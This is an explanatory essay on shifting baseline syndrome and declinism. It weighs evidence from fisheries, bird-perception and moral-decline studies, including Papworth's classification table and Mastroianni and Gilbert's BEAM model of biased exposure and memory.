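# Shifting baseline syndrome and declinism: when people miss real decline and when they see decline that is not there

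## The two claims and how a misjudgment of change is identified

Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency to underestimate real long-term change because people's idea of normal shifts as conditions change. Declinism is the tendency to believe that a society or its members are getting worse, whether or not the record supports this. Both involve comparing the present with a baseline, the past state people use to judge whether things have changed. Most research on shifting baselines comes from ecology and conservation and concerns losses of fish, forests and birds. Research on declinism as a bias comes mainly from psychology and concerns subjects such as honesty, kindness and the quality of the young.

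The two ideas are hard to reconcile. If people adapt to loss, a society that is losing something should be full of people who think all is well, but if people always think things are getting worse, complaints of decline should be common even where nothing has declined. Suppose a retired angler says the river used to hold far more fish. On the shifting-baseline view, he is a valuable witness, one of the few people left who remember a real abundance, while on the declinist view the same remark is what old people have always said.

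### Where the two ideas come from

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named shifting baseline syndrome in 1995, in a one-page essay about his own profession titled *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. As Soga and Gaston summarise the argument in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the species and stock sizes they found at the start of their careers as the untouched condition, and they judge later catches against it. The next cohort starts with a smaller stock and does the same. Each cohort may notice the loss within its own career, but nobody adds up the losses across cohorts. Pauly wrote the essay in a hurry, and he recalls in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that a journal editor needed something to fill an empty page. He had no room for a survey, so he proposed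 the pattern and left others to test it.

H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, reported the pattern much earlier, in 1903. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites his account of fishers who were asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Their opinions changed evenly from the younger fishers to the older, and Dannevig took this as plain evidence of what was happening to the cod. He may well have been right, but inferring the state of the fish from the ages of the people complaining is risky, for reasons discussed below.

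A separate line of work began with interviews of 72 first, third and fifth graders from a poor neighbourhood in Houston, a city of oil refineries. Kahn and Friedman reported in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995) that most of the children thought polluting a waterway broke a moral obligation. Kahn later recalled in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, but only one-third thought Houston had any. He thought this was because they had little experience of a cleaner place to compare it with. He went on to develop the idea of environmental generational amnesia, which he defines in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026) as each generation building its understanding of a normal natural world from the environment of its childhood.

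Kahn distinguishes generational amnesia from Pauly's syndrome. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* (2026), he argues that people with Pauly's syndrome can be corrected by the historical record, whereas a sense of normal formed in early childhood is much harder to change. He also calls the evidence modest, which seems fair. The Houston result describes how children saw the state of one city at one time. The study had no older group for comparison and didn't test whether the children missed a change, so the result fits the idea of generational amnesia but doesn't establish it.

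People complained of decline long before anyone diagnosed the complaint as declinism. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) quotes the Roman historian Livy on the moral collapse of his fellow citizens, some two thousand years ago. Edward Gibbon blamed Rome's fall on a loss of civic virtue, and Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918) gave the outlook its popular name. Historians usually use "declinism" to mean a doctrine about civilisations or great powers, while psychologists use it to mean a predisposition to see decline, which anyone might have.

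Rosy retrospection, which often appears alongside declinism, is the narrower tendency to remember the past as better than one judged it to be at the time. In the standard demonstration, published in 1997, Terence Mitchell and colleagues followed people before, during and after their holidays and found that most rated the trip more highly afterwards than while they were on it. This tendency could contribute to declinism, because the present looks worse when compared with an idealized past. But someone who remembered the past accurately could still become a declinist by reading only bad news about the present. Mastroianni and Gilbert combine the two routes in a mechanism they call biased exposure and memory (BEAM), in which people hear mostly bad news about the present and forget bad news from the past faster than good news.

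### Why opinions alone cannot show either bias

Both claims depend on comparing perceived change with actual change. To show a shifting baseline, a researcher has to show that something changed and that people perceived less change than there was. To show declinism as an error, the researcher has to show that people perceived a decline that did not occur. A poll in which most people say the streets are dirtier than they were shows neither, because it does not measure whether the streets got dirtier. Papworth and colleagues (2009) made evidence of both actual and perceived change a formal requirement for identifying shifting baselines. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that any study of such misperceptions has to compare what people perceive with environmental data.

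The data must also be independent of memory, which even old written records may not be. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares written archives with natural traces of droughts and floods over several centuries, and finds that the two differ systematically, in ways that fit a bias in perception. The people who kept the archives recorded what seemed abnormal compared with the years they had just lived through.

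The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert tracked morality using surveys repeated over decades, comparing what people said about their contemporaries at the time of each survey. Respondents didn't have to remember the past, so memory cannot have distorted the trend. But their answers are still opinions, and Mastroianni and Gilbert concede that such measures are not definitive.

A comparison of old and young people's answers means little until the researcher knows which years each person has in mind. Official figures that Gao and colleagues collected for a stretch of the Songhua River in Harbin, China, show 79 fish species in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after a clean-up and restocking. A resident who compares 2020 with the 1970s would be right to report a loss, and one who arrived in 2000 would be right to report a large gain, so answers can differ with length of experience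 even when nobody is mistaken.

### The table of Papworth and colleagues

Papworth and colleagues sorted the possible cases into four groups, according to whether the world changed and whether people's reports of change differ with age or experience.

In the first case, the world has changed, and older people describe a richer past while younger people do not. This is generational amnesia, the form of shifting baselines in which younger people never learn what conditions were like before their own experience. It can happen without anyone forgetting anything, because older people did not pass their knowledge on.

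If the world has changed and people of all ages give the same report, they may all have noticed the change, in which case there is no error to explain, or they may all have missed it. They can miss it in two ways. In personal amnesia, a person who lived through a change comes to believe that the past was like the present. If a village has lost its sparrows, for example, a resident with personal amnesia says there were never many. In change blindness, a person fails to notice the change and goes on describing past conditions as current, so a resident says the village still has plenty of sparrows. Both residents would answer "no change" to a survey, and telling them apart requires asking how many sparrows there are now.

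When the world has not changed but reports differ by age, some people are recalling a change that did not happen. Papworth and colleagues call this a memory illusion, a term that also covers recalling a change as larger than it was. A survey in this case can look exactly like one taken under generational amnesia, with older people describing a decline and younger people describing none. This is the weakness in Dannevig's reasoning about the cod, since only a count of the fish can distinguish the two cases. The problem remains, and *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a systematic review that relies on comparisons between generations, acknowledges memory illusion as a possible source of bias in them.

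In the last cell nothing has changed, and people of all ages agree that nothing has.

| | Reports differ by age or experience | Reports do not differ by age |
|---|---|---|
| **The world changed** | Generational amnesia | Accurate perception, personal amnesia or change blindness |
| **The world did not change** | Memory illusion | Accurate perception |
| **The world did not change, and people report decline** | Memory illusion, if mainly the old report it | Declinism shared by all ages (missing from the original table) |

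The bottom right entry is an addition to the original table, which has no place for a decline that never happened but that young and old report alike. Mastroianni and Gilbert found roughly this pattern for morality. They asked Americans how kind, honest, nice and good people were in 2020, in the year the respondent turned 20 and in the year the respondent was born. Older respondents reported a larger total drop, but over more years, so the perceived decline per year was the same for young and old. In two surveys that gave everyone the same dates, age made no detectable difference, but in another, covering 2005 to 2020, older people perceived somewhat more decline.

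The omission matters because agreement between generations looks like corroboration. Suppose a researcher with only the original table found that twenty-year-olds and seventy-year-olds both reported that something had got worse. The researcher would be inclined to classify this as an accurate perception of real change.

The table also leaves out the direction of change. Soga and Gaston, and Gao and colleagues, allow that baselines can also shift upward during a recovery, so that people fail to notice the gain. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* describes a case that is hard to classify. Its participants did not, on average, think that young people were getting better on any trait, even though one of the traits, the ability to delay gratification, has been rising over generations. This could be because they raised their idea of normal as children improved, or because they were declinists about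 the young.

Gao and colleagues define shifting baseline syndrome broadly, counting change blindness and memory illusion as parts of it. Under that definition, an imagined decline is also a case of the syndrome, so the term no longer contrasts with declinism. The narrower definition, which covers only real change that people miss or underestimate, keeps the two distinct.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

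The simpler terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" help in comparing the two biases. Suppose a man eats lunch in the same canteen every day, and the kitchen weighs its portions. Over two years, the helping of rice falls from 300 grams to 250. If he says the helpings have shrunk, he has correctly reported a real decline, which is a hit. If he says they are the same, that is a miss. If the kitchen has served 300 grams throughout and he says the helpings have shrunk, that is a false alarm.

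Shifting baseline syndrome is then a claim that misses are common, and declinism is a claim that false alarms are common. Both can be true, since the same man might complain about his helping of rice, which has not changed, and never notice that his helping of fish has halved. Hits alone prove little, because a diner who complains every day will be right whenever the helpings shrink, yet we learn nothing from his complaints. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how often he complains when the helpings have shrunk divided by how often he complains when they have not.

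Gao and colleagues distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. An error of omission is a loss of information, for instance through inattention or forgetting. An error of commission is a distortion, as when someone absorbs a false report. These terms describe causes of misjudgment, and they do not always correspond to misses and false alarms. One woman in Harbin told the researchers, based on television programmes, that the river had never been seriously polluted in the twenty-first century. They class this as an error of commission because she had learned something untrue, but it made her miss a real deterioration.

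### Perceiving a change and accepting it

The man in the canteen might know that his rice has gone from 300 grams to 250 and not mind. He would then have a low standard, or perhaps a small appetite, but he would not have misperceived the change. The literature on shifting baselines tends not to separate standards from perception. Soga and Gaston define the syndrome as a gradual change in the accepted norms for the natural environment, which is about standards, but elsewhere describe it as people falsely perceiving less change than has occurred, which is about perception. They are more careful when they set out causes and effects, and list tolerance of degradation as a consequence of the syndrome.

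One of Soga and Gaston's examples shows why the distinction matters. In north-central Arizona, a century without fire has made the pine forests much denser. In a 2008 study, Ostergren and colleagues found that people living near the forests were less willing than others to support thinning them, and inferred that these residents had grown used to dense stands and had trouble seeing a thinned forest as healthy. That inference may be right, but a resident could know exactly how open the forest was in 1900 and still prefer it thick. Soga and Gaston note that there is no single correct baseline to aim for in conservation. Whether the forest became denser, however, is a factual question, and a poll about thinning does not show whether residents would answer it correctly.

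A moving standard, a change in what people mean by a word such as "heavy" or "honest", can also keep ratings level while conditions change. Mastroianni and Gilbert give the example of Los Angeles residents who called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, though it may have grown enormously in between. This problem can distort any record built from repeated surveys, including their own. They respond that most of their questions concerned specific acts, such as whether the respondent had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue, and that the meaning of "stranger" is unlikely to have changed much in a decade. This is a good defence for those questions but a weaker one for the few that asked about morality in general.

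The syndrome's name causes a last confusion, because ecologists sometimes say that a baseline has shifted when they mean that the ecosystem has changed. Alleway and colleagues discuss the case of southern Australia, where oyster reefs became functionally extinct and later generations did not know that reefs had existed on any such scale. The syndrome is this ignorance, not the biological change that preceded it. Soga and Gaston accordingly treat degradation as a condition for the syndrome and not as a cause. A coast can lose its reefs without any shift in baseline if everyone remembers them.

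## Shifting baseline syndrome: how real decline goes unnoticed

Suppose the stock of fish in a bay falls by 2% a year. Nobody could tell a single season's fall from bad luck. A skipper who works there for thirty years sees the stock fall by about 45%, which is hard to miss if he remembers his first season. His successor starts from that lower level and sees the stock fall by about 45% over the next thirty years, as does the skipper after him. By the end of the third career, the stock is 84% smaller than it was at the start of the first, but no skipper has seen it fall by more than about 45%.

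### How a large loss drops out of view

Anyone with a count covering all ninety years could work out the 84%, but people can miss a decline when there is no such count, as is usually the case. The conservation scientist Lizzie Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, notes that long-term biological records are often unavailable, which is one reason conservationists ask local people about the past. Even in Britain, volunteers only began the national census of common breeding birds in 1962. A record also helps only the people who have heard about it.

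Without a count, what people know about the early bay depends on who is still fishing there. Skippers retire and die, and newcomers who never saw the early bay replace them. When many people move house, the same loss of knowledge can happen much faster. In a new town where most residents arrived within the last ten years, hardly anyone can compare it with what was there before.

Turnover would do little harm if young fishers learned from older ones how many fish there used to be. But often nobody tells them, and those who are told may take it for a boast. The simplest explanation for the few fish they see is then that there were never many. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes this among fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, who haul nets in from the beach. Of the older fishers, 73% recognised that fishing had depleted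 a certain shark, while beginners believed that the shark was naturally rare. Species that fishers once ignored or used as bait have become their main catch.

The explanation so far doesn't require anyone to forget anything, but in personal amnesia the skipper's own idea of normal changes during his career. If he compares each season only with the one five years earlier, he sees a fall of about 10%, which he can blame on the weather. Jones describes memory processes that could produce this. Memories of particular events lose their context over time and turn into general impressions, and people tend to believe that the past resembled the present. But people also remember their youth unusually well, which should protect the skipper's memory of his first seasons. We therefore can't tell from theory alone how common personal amnesia is.

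### Forgetting the paddlefish

The best evidence that a community can lose knowledge quickly comes from the Yangtze, which used to hold the Chinese paddlefish, a fish that could grow to seven metres, and the baiji, a freshwater dolphin. Paddlefish numbers fell steeply in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s. The last photographic record of a baiji in the river dates from 2002 (Mongabay, 2020), and a survey in 2006 found none.

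For *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities* (2010), Turvey, Barrett and colleagues interviewed people along the river in 2008 about the baiji and the paddlefish. Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010) gives the main figures. The interviewers spoke to 599 people aged 22 to 90, helping them with photographs, local names and descriptions. About 90% had heard of the baiji and 66% of the paddlefish. But among those who started fishing after the mid-1990s, more than 70% had never heard of the paddlefish, and 23% had never heard of the baiji. Turvey recalled old fishermen explaining how to catch paddlefish on long lines, or what baiji tasted like, while a man of 30 or 40 sitting a couple of metres away had no idea what they were talking about.

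The baiji probably lasted longer in memory because it featured in legends and, later, in conservation campaigns. The paddlefish had been an important food but got almost no publicity. It also disappeared from catches earlier, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the publicity helped.

This evidence is stronger in one respect than that of most studies of shifting baselines, because nobody doubts that the animals existed, even if older fishermen might have exaggerated the size of the paddlefish they caught. However, young fishermen who didn't know about the paddlefish could still have known that fishing was getting worse, without knowing how much the river had once held. According to official figures, the annual fish harvest fell by 77% between the 1950s and the 1990s. *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems* reports that the fishery for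 Reeves' shad, one of the most important on the middle and lower river until the mid-1970s, closed in 1987. More than 90% of the fishermen in Turvey's survey did not want their children to take up fishing, which suggests that they were dissatisfied with it.

Turvey also saw a practical use for the finding. If people stop talking about an animal soon after they stop seeing it, a recent report of a supposedly extinct species might be worth following up.

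### What villagers and birdwatchers remembered

Papworth and colleagues tested their own criteria in the Yorkshire village of Cherry Burton. They asked 50 residents to name the village's three most common birds in 2006 and twenty years earlier, then compared the answers with bird counts. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) reports that young and old identified the current birds equally well, but older residents were more accurate about the past, as generational amnesia would predict. People who thought nothing had changed tended to name the birds that were common in 2006, which suggests personal amnesia.

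But the three most common birds barely changed. They were wood pigeons, feral pigeons and starlings in the earlier period, and by 2006 the blackbird had replaced the feral pigeon. Someone who gave the 2006 list for both dates still got two of the three earlier birds right, so the test for amnesia depended on one bird, in a sample of 50 people. That change in the list also wasn't much of a decline.

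The researchers also asked whether four familiar species had become more or less common, which was a better test. House sparrows and starlings had declined, while wood pigeons and blue tits had increased. Older residents were more often right about the sparrow, the starling and the wood pigeon. An older person who assumed that everything was declining would have been wrong about the wood pigeon. Imperial College London attributes the greater accuracy to age, but the paper links it to how long people had lived in the village.

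In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test with 330 people in south-east England and ten bird species. Participants ranked the species they recognised from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they turned 18. They also judged whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same since then. The researchers compared each participant's answers with bird counts for their county in the relevant years.

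Age made no detectable difference to how well people ranked the birds in the present, but older people's rankings for the year they turned 18 matched the counts better than younger people's did. Jones, whose thesis reprints the study, gives the effect as 0.007 per year of age on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. The correlation would therefore be about 0.28 higher for someone forty years older, which is a sizeable advantage.

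However, older people were no better at judging whether each species had increased or declined. When Jones later combined British and Finnish data, agreement about trends again varied between species but not between participants. The usual account of generational amnesia, in which young people misjudge change because they don't know about a time before their own, does not easily explain these results, because everyone was asked about their own lifetime. A 25-year-old had to remember seven years back and a 65-year-old forty-seven, yet older people tended to remember the past more accurately. Perhaps younger people had paid less attention to birds when they were 18. Jones and colleagues suggest that the generations had different contact with nature in childhood, though they found no difference in how often young and old encountered it at the time of the survey.

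Personal amnesia was rare. Of 199 people who had lived in the region both at 18 and at the time of the survey, 37 ranked the birds in the same order for both dates. Jones and colleagues diagnosed personal amnesia only if the person's present ranking also matched the counts exactly, which was true of four people (2% of the 199). A looser criterion would have identified more people. But across all ages, participants' rankings generally matched the counts better for the past than for the present, which is also evidence against the idea that people overwrite the past with the present.

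Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether misjudging the past makes people care less about a decline, so they also asked how much conservation attention each species deserved, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table below gives the recorded changes in England over roughly four or five decades to 2016 for the three species that had declined most and two that had increased.

| Species | Recorded change | Did older people want more attention for it? |
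|---|---|---|
| Tree pipit | −86% | Yes |
| Cuckoo | −77% | No detectable difference |
| House sparrow | −70% | Yes |
| Blue tit | +24% | Yes, a similar tendency |
| Goldfinch | +120% | Yes, a similar tendency |

Each extra year of age raised the odds of a higher score by 3.6% for the house sparrow and 3.1% for the tree pipit. In their abstract, Jones and colleagues claim this effect for three declining species, but their results show it for only two. They attribute it to generational amnesia, since younger people who don't know about a decline see less need to act. But older people also wanted more attention for blue tits and goldfinches, which had become more common. So the age difference may reflect a general concern for garden birds and have little to do with remembering a loss. The tree pipit results are better evidence that perception matters. Compared with people who thought the tree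 pipit was declining, those who thought its numbers were stable had 85% lower odds of giving it a higher score.

Most of the participants probably knew more about birds than the general public, because the researchers recruited them through newsletters, blogs and social media aimed at academics, conservation charities and birdwatchers. Amnesia could easily be more common among people who never look at birds, although people who never knew which birds were common can't have forgotten it.

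### Counting the studies

In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), Soga and Gaston collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages or experience perceive the environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of these measures, though in many studies this meant only that they reported more change. Younger people had the higher baseline in nine, and the other 13 were unclear or conflicting.

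The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average their results, so they used vote counting, which tallies the direction of each measure's result regardless of its size or statistical significance. When a measure contained several results, at least about 70% of them had to agree for it to count. Excluding unclear cases, older people held higher baselines in 55 of 64 measures, or 86%. If age made no difference, the measures should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 55 to 9 would almost never occur by chance. Including the unclear cases lowers the share to 71%.

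A vote count can show that a pattern is common but not that it is strong. It gives a survey of eleven fishers the same weight as a survey of a thousand farmers, and a tiny difference between generations the same weight as a huge one. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worse water quality and less available water was over 70% lower among the younger generations than among the older ones, while other studies found almost no difference. The studies' average quality score was 2 out of 5, and only half controlled for even one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the result.

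The data also cover a narrower range of topics and people than the word "global" suggests. Of the 77 measures, 42 concern climate change, and 60 come from people who work in primary industries, mostly farmers and fishers. Only five concern biodiversity loss, the subject of the bird studies above, and two of those were unclear.

Researchers and journals sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, and this publication bias may have inflated the count. It is a particular worry for natural resources, mainly fisheries, where older people held higher baselines in 22 of the 23 measures. Fisheries researchers often set out to look for age differences, because the syndrome was first proposed in their field, and studies that found none may have gone unpublished. In climate research, where age was less often the main question, older people held higher baselines in 24 of 31 measures. This lower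 proportion may be closer to the truth, although declines in fish stocks may also have been easier to notice than changes in rainfall.

A more basic problem is that older people have lived through more change, so they should report more of it even if everyone's account is accurate. In the Gulf of California, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations, and the oldest named many more species and fishing grounds as depleted than the youngest did. Jones and colleagues object that without matching biological data, such interviews mainly show that the fishers had different experiences. Most of the studies in the review lacked detailed local records of past conditions, so it is also hard to rule out that some older people exaggerated the change.

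All 73 studies compared people of different ages at one moment, and none followed people's baselines over time. Suppose a survey finds that 70-year-olds describe a richer forest than 30-year-olds do. Today's 30-year-olds might describe a poorer forest all their lives, in which case the community's baseline will fall as older people die. Or they might learn about the forest as they age and, in forty years, describe it much as today's 70-year-olds do. Only a repeated survey could distinguish these possibilities. The review therefore shows widespread differences between generations, which shifting baselines would produce, but it does not show that baselines are shifting.

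### People who did not seem to have forgotten

Pauly's original essay was about experts, so they ought to be a good group in which to look for the syndrome, but earlier research on them was weak. Jones found only three previous studies of people who manage or study nature, and none directly compared their perceptions with independent biological records. One study of coral reef scientists in Florida, for example, used the scientists' own testimony to establish that the reefs had changed.

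Jones therefore asked 44 people who managed or monitored birds on British nature reserves about six species. They estimated each bird's current and maximum numbers on their reserve, set a target for it, and judged its long-term trend. Jones paired more experienced people with less experienced ones and compared their answers. If Pauly was right, the less experienced people should have remembered smaller maximum populations and set lower targets. Jones found that experience had no significant effect on these judgments for any of the species.

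With only 44 people, a study can easily miss a real effect. Jones calculated that a larger sample might detect a difference, but one too small to matter much in practice. That estimate comes from the same 44 people, so it is also uncertain. Jones shows elsewhere in the thesis that when a sample covers a narrow range of experience, researchers may need up to 45% more participants to detect the same relationship. The result still makes sense, because people who run reserves can often look up past counts, such as how many lapwings nested there in 1985, and don't have to rely on what they have seen themselves.

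Ordinary residents of Harbin also judged environmental change more accurately than the theory might suggest. Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people about Qunli New Town, a district built over farmland, fishponds and marsh, and about the nearby river. Conditions there had worsened until around 2009 and then improved. The researchers asked how green space, water quality and the number of fish species had changed since each person first knew the area. Most respondents answered correctly on all three. They were least sure about fish, since few residents ever see them.

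People who had known the area longer tended to know more about it, regardless of age. In a 14-question quiz about past and present conditions, ten fewer years of experience with the area predicted about 16% fewer correct answers, other things being equal. This fits the Yorkshire result, where years in the village mattered, and suggests that many studies use age as a rough substitute for time spent in a place.

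However, people who had lived in the old town or visited it often knew less about the new one. An 88-year-old retired engineer who used to work at a pumping plant there knew the old town well, but he saw no reason to go back and so knew little about what had replaced it.

The survey gives some idea of which steps in the mechanism matter most. When Gao and colleagues asked people why they were unsure of their answers, 34% said they were newcomers, 32% said they paid little attention to nature on their visits, and 16% said they had forgotten something they once knew. But the last figure leaves out personal amnesia, because people can only report the forgetting they know about.

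The high share of correct answers may also overstate what residents knew, because respondents generally tended to say that things had improved. This was the right answer for anyone who arrived after the turning point, so a resident who knew nothing about the river but assumed the city was getting better would have scored well. Gao and colleagues count the same answer as personal amnesia among people who had known the area before 2009, because these people had lived through the decline and reported only the recovery. That label is debatable in some cases. The official count of fish species rose from 56 in 1990 to 64 in 2020, so someone who arrived in 1990 and reported more species was right about the overall change but left out the bad years in between.

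### When nature recovers

Baselines should shift during a recovery for the same reasons they shift during a decline. A child who grows up beside the Songhua River today may take the fish there now as normal, and so underestimate both the original loss and the later gain. Ecologists call this upward shift "lifting baselines". They worry that people who don't know a river was once dirty will see little point in the rules that keep it clean.

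When a decline is followed by a recovery, older people also don't always have higher baselines than younger people. In Harbin, people who first got to know the river around 2000 would have the lowest baseline, while both older residents and recent arrivals would have higher ones. A study that tests only whether baselines rise or fall with age could miss this pattern.

There is little evidence of lifting baselines. Younger people held the higher baseline in only nine of the 77 measures in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. Soga and Gaston can't tell whether lifting baselines are rare or few researchers have looked for them. Nearly all the studies came from places where the environment was getting worse, so there were few chances to find them. Among the reserve managers, there was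 weak evidence of a lifting baseline in how highly they ranked one of the six species as a conservation priority.

People can also see a recovery that hasn't happened. Jones cites a small study by Lovell and colleagues in which some participants believed that certain species had increased after a new conservation law, although there was no biological evidence that they had. The researchers called this a "policy placebo effect". People who falsely believe that things have improved could miss a continuing decline even if they remember the past well.

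Most of the remaining evidence on recovery concerns what people want. Leather and Quicke described in 2010 how local people in rural Scotland fiercely opposed turning moorland back into woodland, and how, a generation later, local people prevented the harvest of the same trees because they had come to value them. The younger residents may have thought the wood had always been there, or they may have known its history and valued it anyway. By contrast, Isabella Tree noticed that the oldest visitors to Knepp, a Sussex estate that its owners returned to a wilder state, tended to welcome a landscape like the one they had known in their youth. Younger people, who had grown up with tidy farmland, were more critical of the change.

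## Declinism: how people come to see decline that records do not show

Researchers can check a birdwatcher's memory against bird counts, but no one has kept a similar record of kind acts over the past seventy years. To test whether people are wrong about moral decline, researchers have to piece together a record from old opinion polls.

### The complaint and the record

Mastroianni and Gilbert first examined how common it is to believe that morals have declined. They found 177 survey questions that asked representative samples of Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people had become more or less honest, kind or respectful. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said things had got worse. The same was true of 86% of 58 similar questions asked in 59 other countries.

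To check the record, they used 107 questions about the present from American surveys, which pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. One example was whether people mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. Almost 4.5 million people answered the questions between 1965 and 2020, and the answers hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in responses.

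This is less decisive than it sounds, because people's answers differ so much that even a noticeable shift in the average explains little of the variation. If the surveys are spread evenly over the years, a steady decline that explains 0.3% of the variation would lower the average by about 0.19 standard deviations from first to last. But people whom Mastroianni and Gilbert asked directly in 2020 reported a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations since 2000. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the record is consistent with a small decline and not with one as large as people report. Some of the ratings could also have stayed level because people's standards shifted.

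Behaviour is a better check than opinions. For decades, researchers have paid volunteers to play games in which each player can cooperate with a stranger or act selfishly. Yuan and colleagues pooled American studies of these games and found that cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. Mastroianni reports in his newsletter, Experimental History, that he and Gilbert explained such a game to people and offered them a bonus for estimating the change correctly. On average, participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by 10 points.

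That is a clear false alarm, and the bonus did not prevent it. But few people have any idea how often strangers cooperated in laboratories in 1956. Participants presumably guessed from a general belief that people are getting worse, so the result is better evidence of how far that belief extends than of how people judge things they have seen for themselves.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also claim that Americans have reported moral decline at the same rate for as long as pollsters have asked, but this claim is weaker. As Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) points out, the 177 items include more than 70 different questions, and the analysis ignores the differences between them. One asks whether crime has increased in the last eight years, and another whether people are as willing to help their neighbours as they were twenty-five years ago. If pollsters asked different questions in different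 decades, the changing mix could hide a trend. Answers to one often-repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics, became clearly more negative over time. Answers to another, about whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend, though they may have dropped after 2004.

This objection doesn't affect the finding that most people complained in most years, but it suggests that people were responding to something when they complained. A constant bias would not produce a change like the one in 2001, when Americans were more satisfied with the country's moral direction in the last three months of the year than in the first three, presumably because of how people behaved after the September 11 attacks.

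### How steady bad news can look like decline

Biased exposure, the first half of BEAM, makes strangers seem worse than they are, because news organisations report a lot of bad behaviour and people pay more attention to it than to good behaviour. But last year's news was just as bad, so exposure alone doesn't explain why people think things used to be better.

The second half of the explanation is biased memory. Bad memories fade faster than good ones, as Mastroianni explains in the Harvard Gazette's *moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023). In his example, being turned down for the school prom is terrible at the time but may become a funny story years later, while a great prom remains a pleasant memory. Psychologists call this the fading affect bias. Mastroianni considers it useful, and says in Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?* (2023) that without it every bad experience would keep hurting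 as much as it did at first.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also give a mathematical model of BEAM, but simple arithmetic can show the idea. Suppose a woman hears about ten acts by strangers every year, always six bad and four good. Each act starts with a weight of 1 in her mind. Every ten years, a bad act loses half of its remaining weight and a good act loses a fifth. Her impression of any year is the total weight of its good acts minus the total weight of its bad ones.

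| Year she is judging | Good acts | Bad acts | Her impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Ten years ago | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Twenty years ago | 2.6 | 1.5 | +1.1 |

She concludes that people have been getting worse for twenty years and that the decline is speeding up. In another twenty years, she will remember this year as fairly good.

In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys, respondents rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020, so most of the perceived fall came in the second decade. But the Covid-19 pandemic began at the end of that decade, and respondents may have had it in mind.

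Now suppose that each year the woman sees her friends do eight good acts and two bad ones. By the same arithmetic, her impression of them is +6.0 for this year and +5.4 for ten years ago, so she thinks they have become nicer. This happens because she had few bad memories to lose, and some of the good ones have faded too. With six good acts and four bad ones, she would see a decline, from +2.8 to +2.0, but a smaller one than among strangers. BEAM therefore predicts that people will see less decline, or even improvement, in a group they mostly hear good things about.

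One weakness is that much of the evidence for the fading affect bias concerns people's memories of their own lives, such as moments of pride and shame. A newspaper story about a stranger's fraud may not fade in the same way as a rejection before the prom. The reader may forget the story, or remember the fraud but forget the year.

### The people they knew

To test the prediction about friends, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 283 Americans to rate how moral people in general were in 2005 and in 2020. They then asked about the people in each respondent's "personal world", meaning everyone the respondent dealt with in everyday life, such as family, colleagues and neighbours.

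Respondents thought that people in general had declined by 0.36 points on the seven-point scale, and that individuals who were adults in both years had declined by 0.15 points. But they thought that the individuals they had personally known throughout had improved by 0.23 points, as BEAM predicts.

The result for people in general depends on which participants are excluded. Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded more than two-fifths of the 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Excluding careless answers is reasonable, but when these participants are included, the overall decline is no longer statistically significant. The improvement among personal acquaintances is significant either way.

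That improvement also has other possible explanations. By 2020, respondents may have lost touch with friends who became dishonest after 2005, so the friends who remained would tend to be those who had stayed honest or improved. People may also really become kinder as they leave their twenties, in which case respondents were right about their friends and wrong only about strangers.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked whether people blame decline on individuals getting worse or on worse generations replacing better ones. They concluded that people blame both, but the evidence about generations is hard to interpret. In a separate survey of 319 people, they measured perceived generational decline by comparing answers about people aged 20 to 35 in 2020 with answers about people aged 80 to 95 in 2005. Someone who thinks the old are always kinder than the young would seem to report a decline, even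 if they thought each generation was as good as the last. The answers about individuals are better evidence because they concern the same people at two dates.

### Before they were born

BEAM also predicts that people will see no decline in a period they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this by asking 387 Americans to rate people in general at five points in time: 40 years before the respondent was born, 20 years before, the year of birth, the year the respondent turned 20, and 2021. The average ratings were 5.05, 5.14, 5.13, 4.96 and 4.27. Respondents saw a decline only after their birth, most of it since they were 20.

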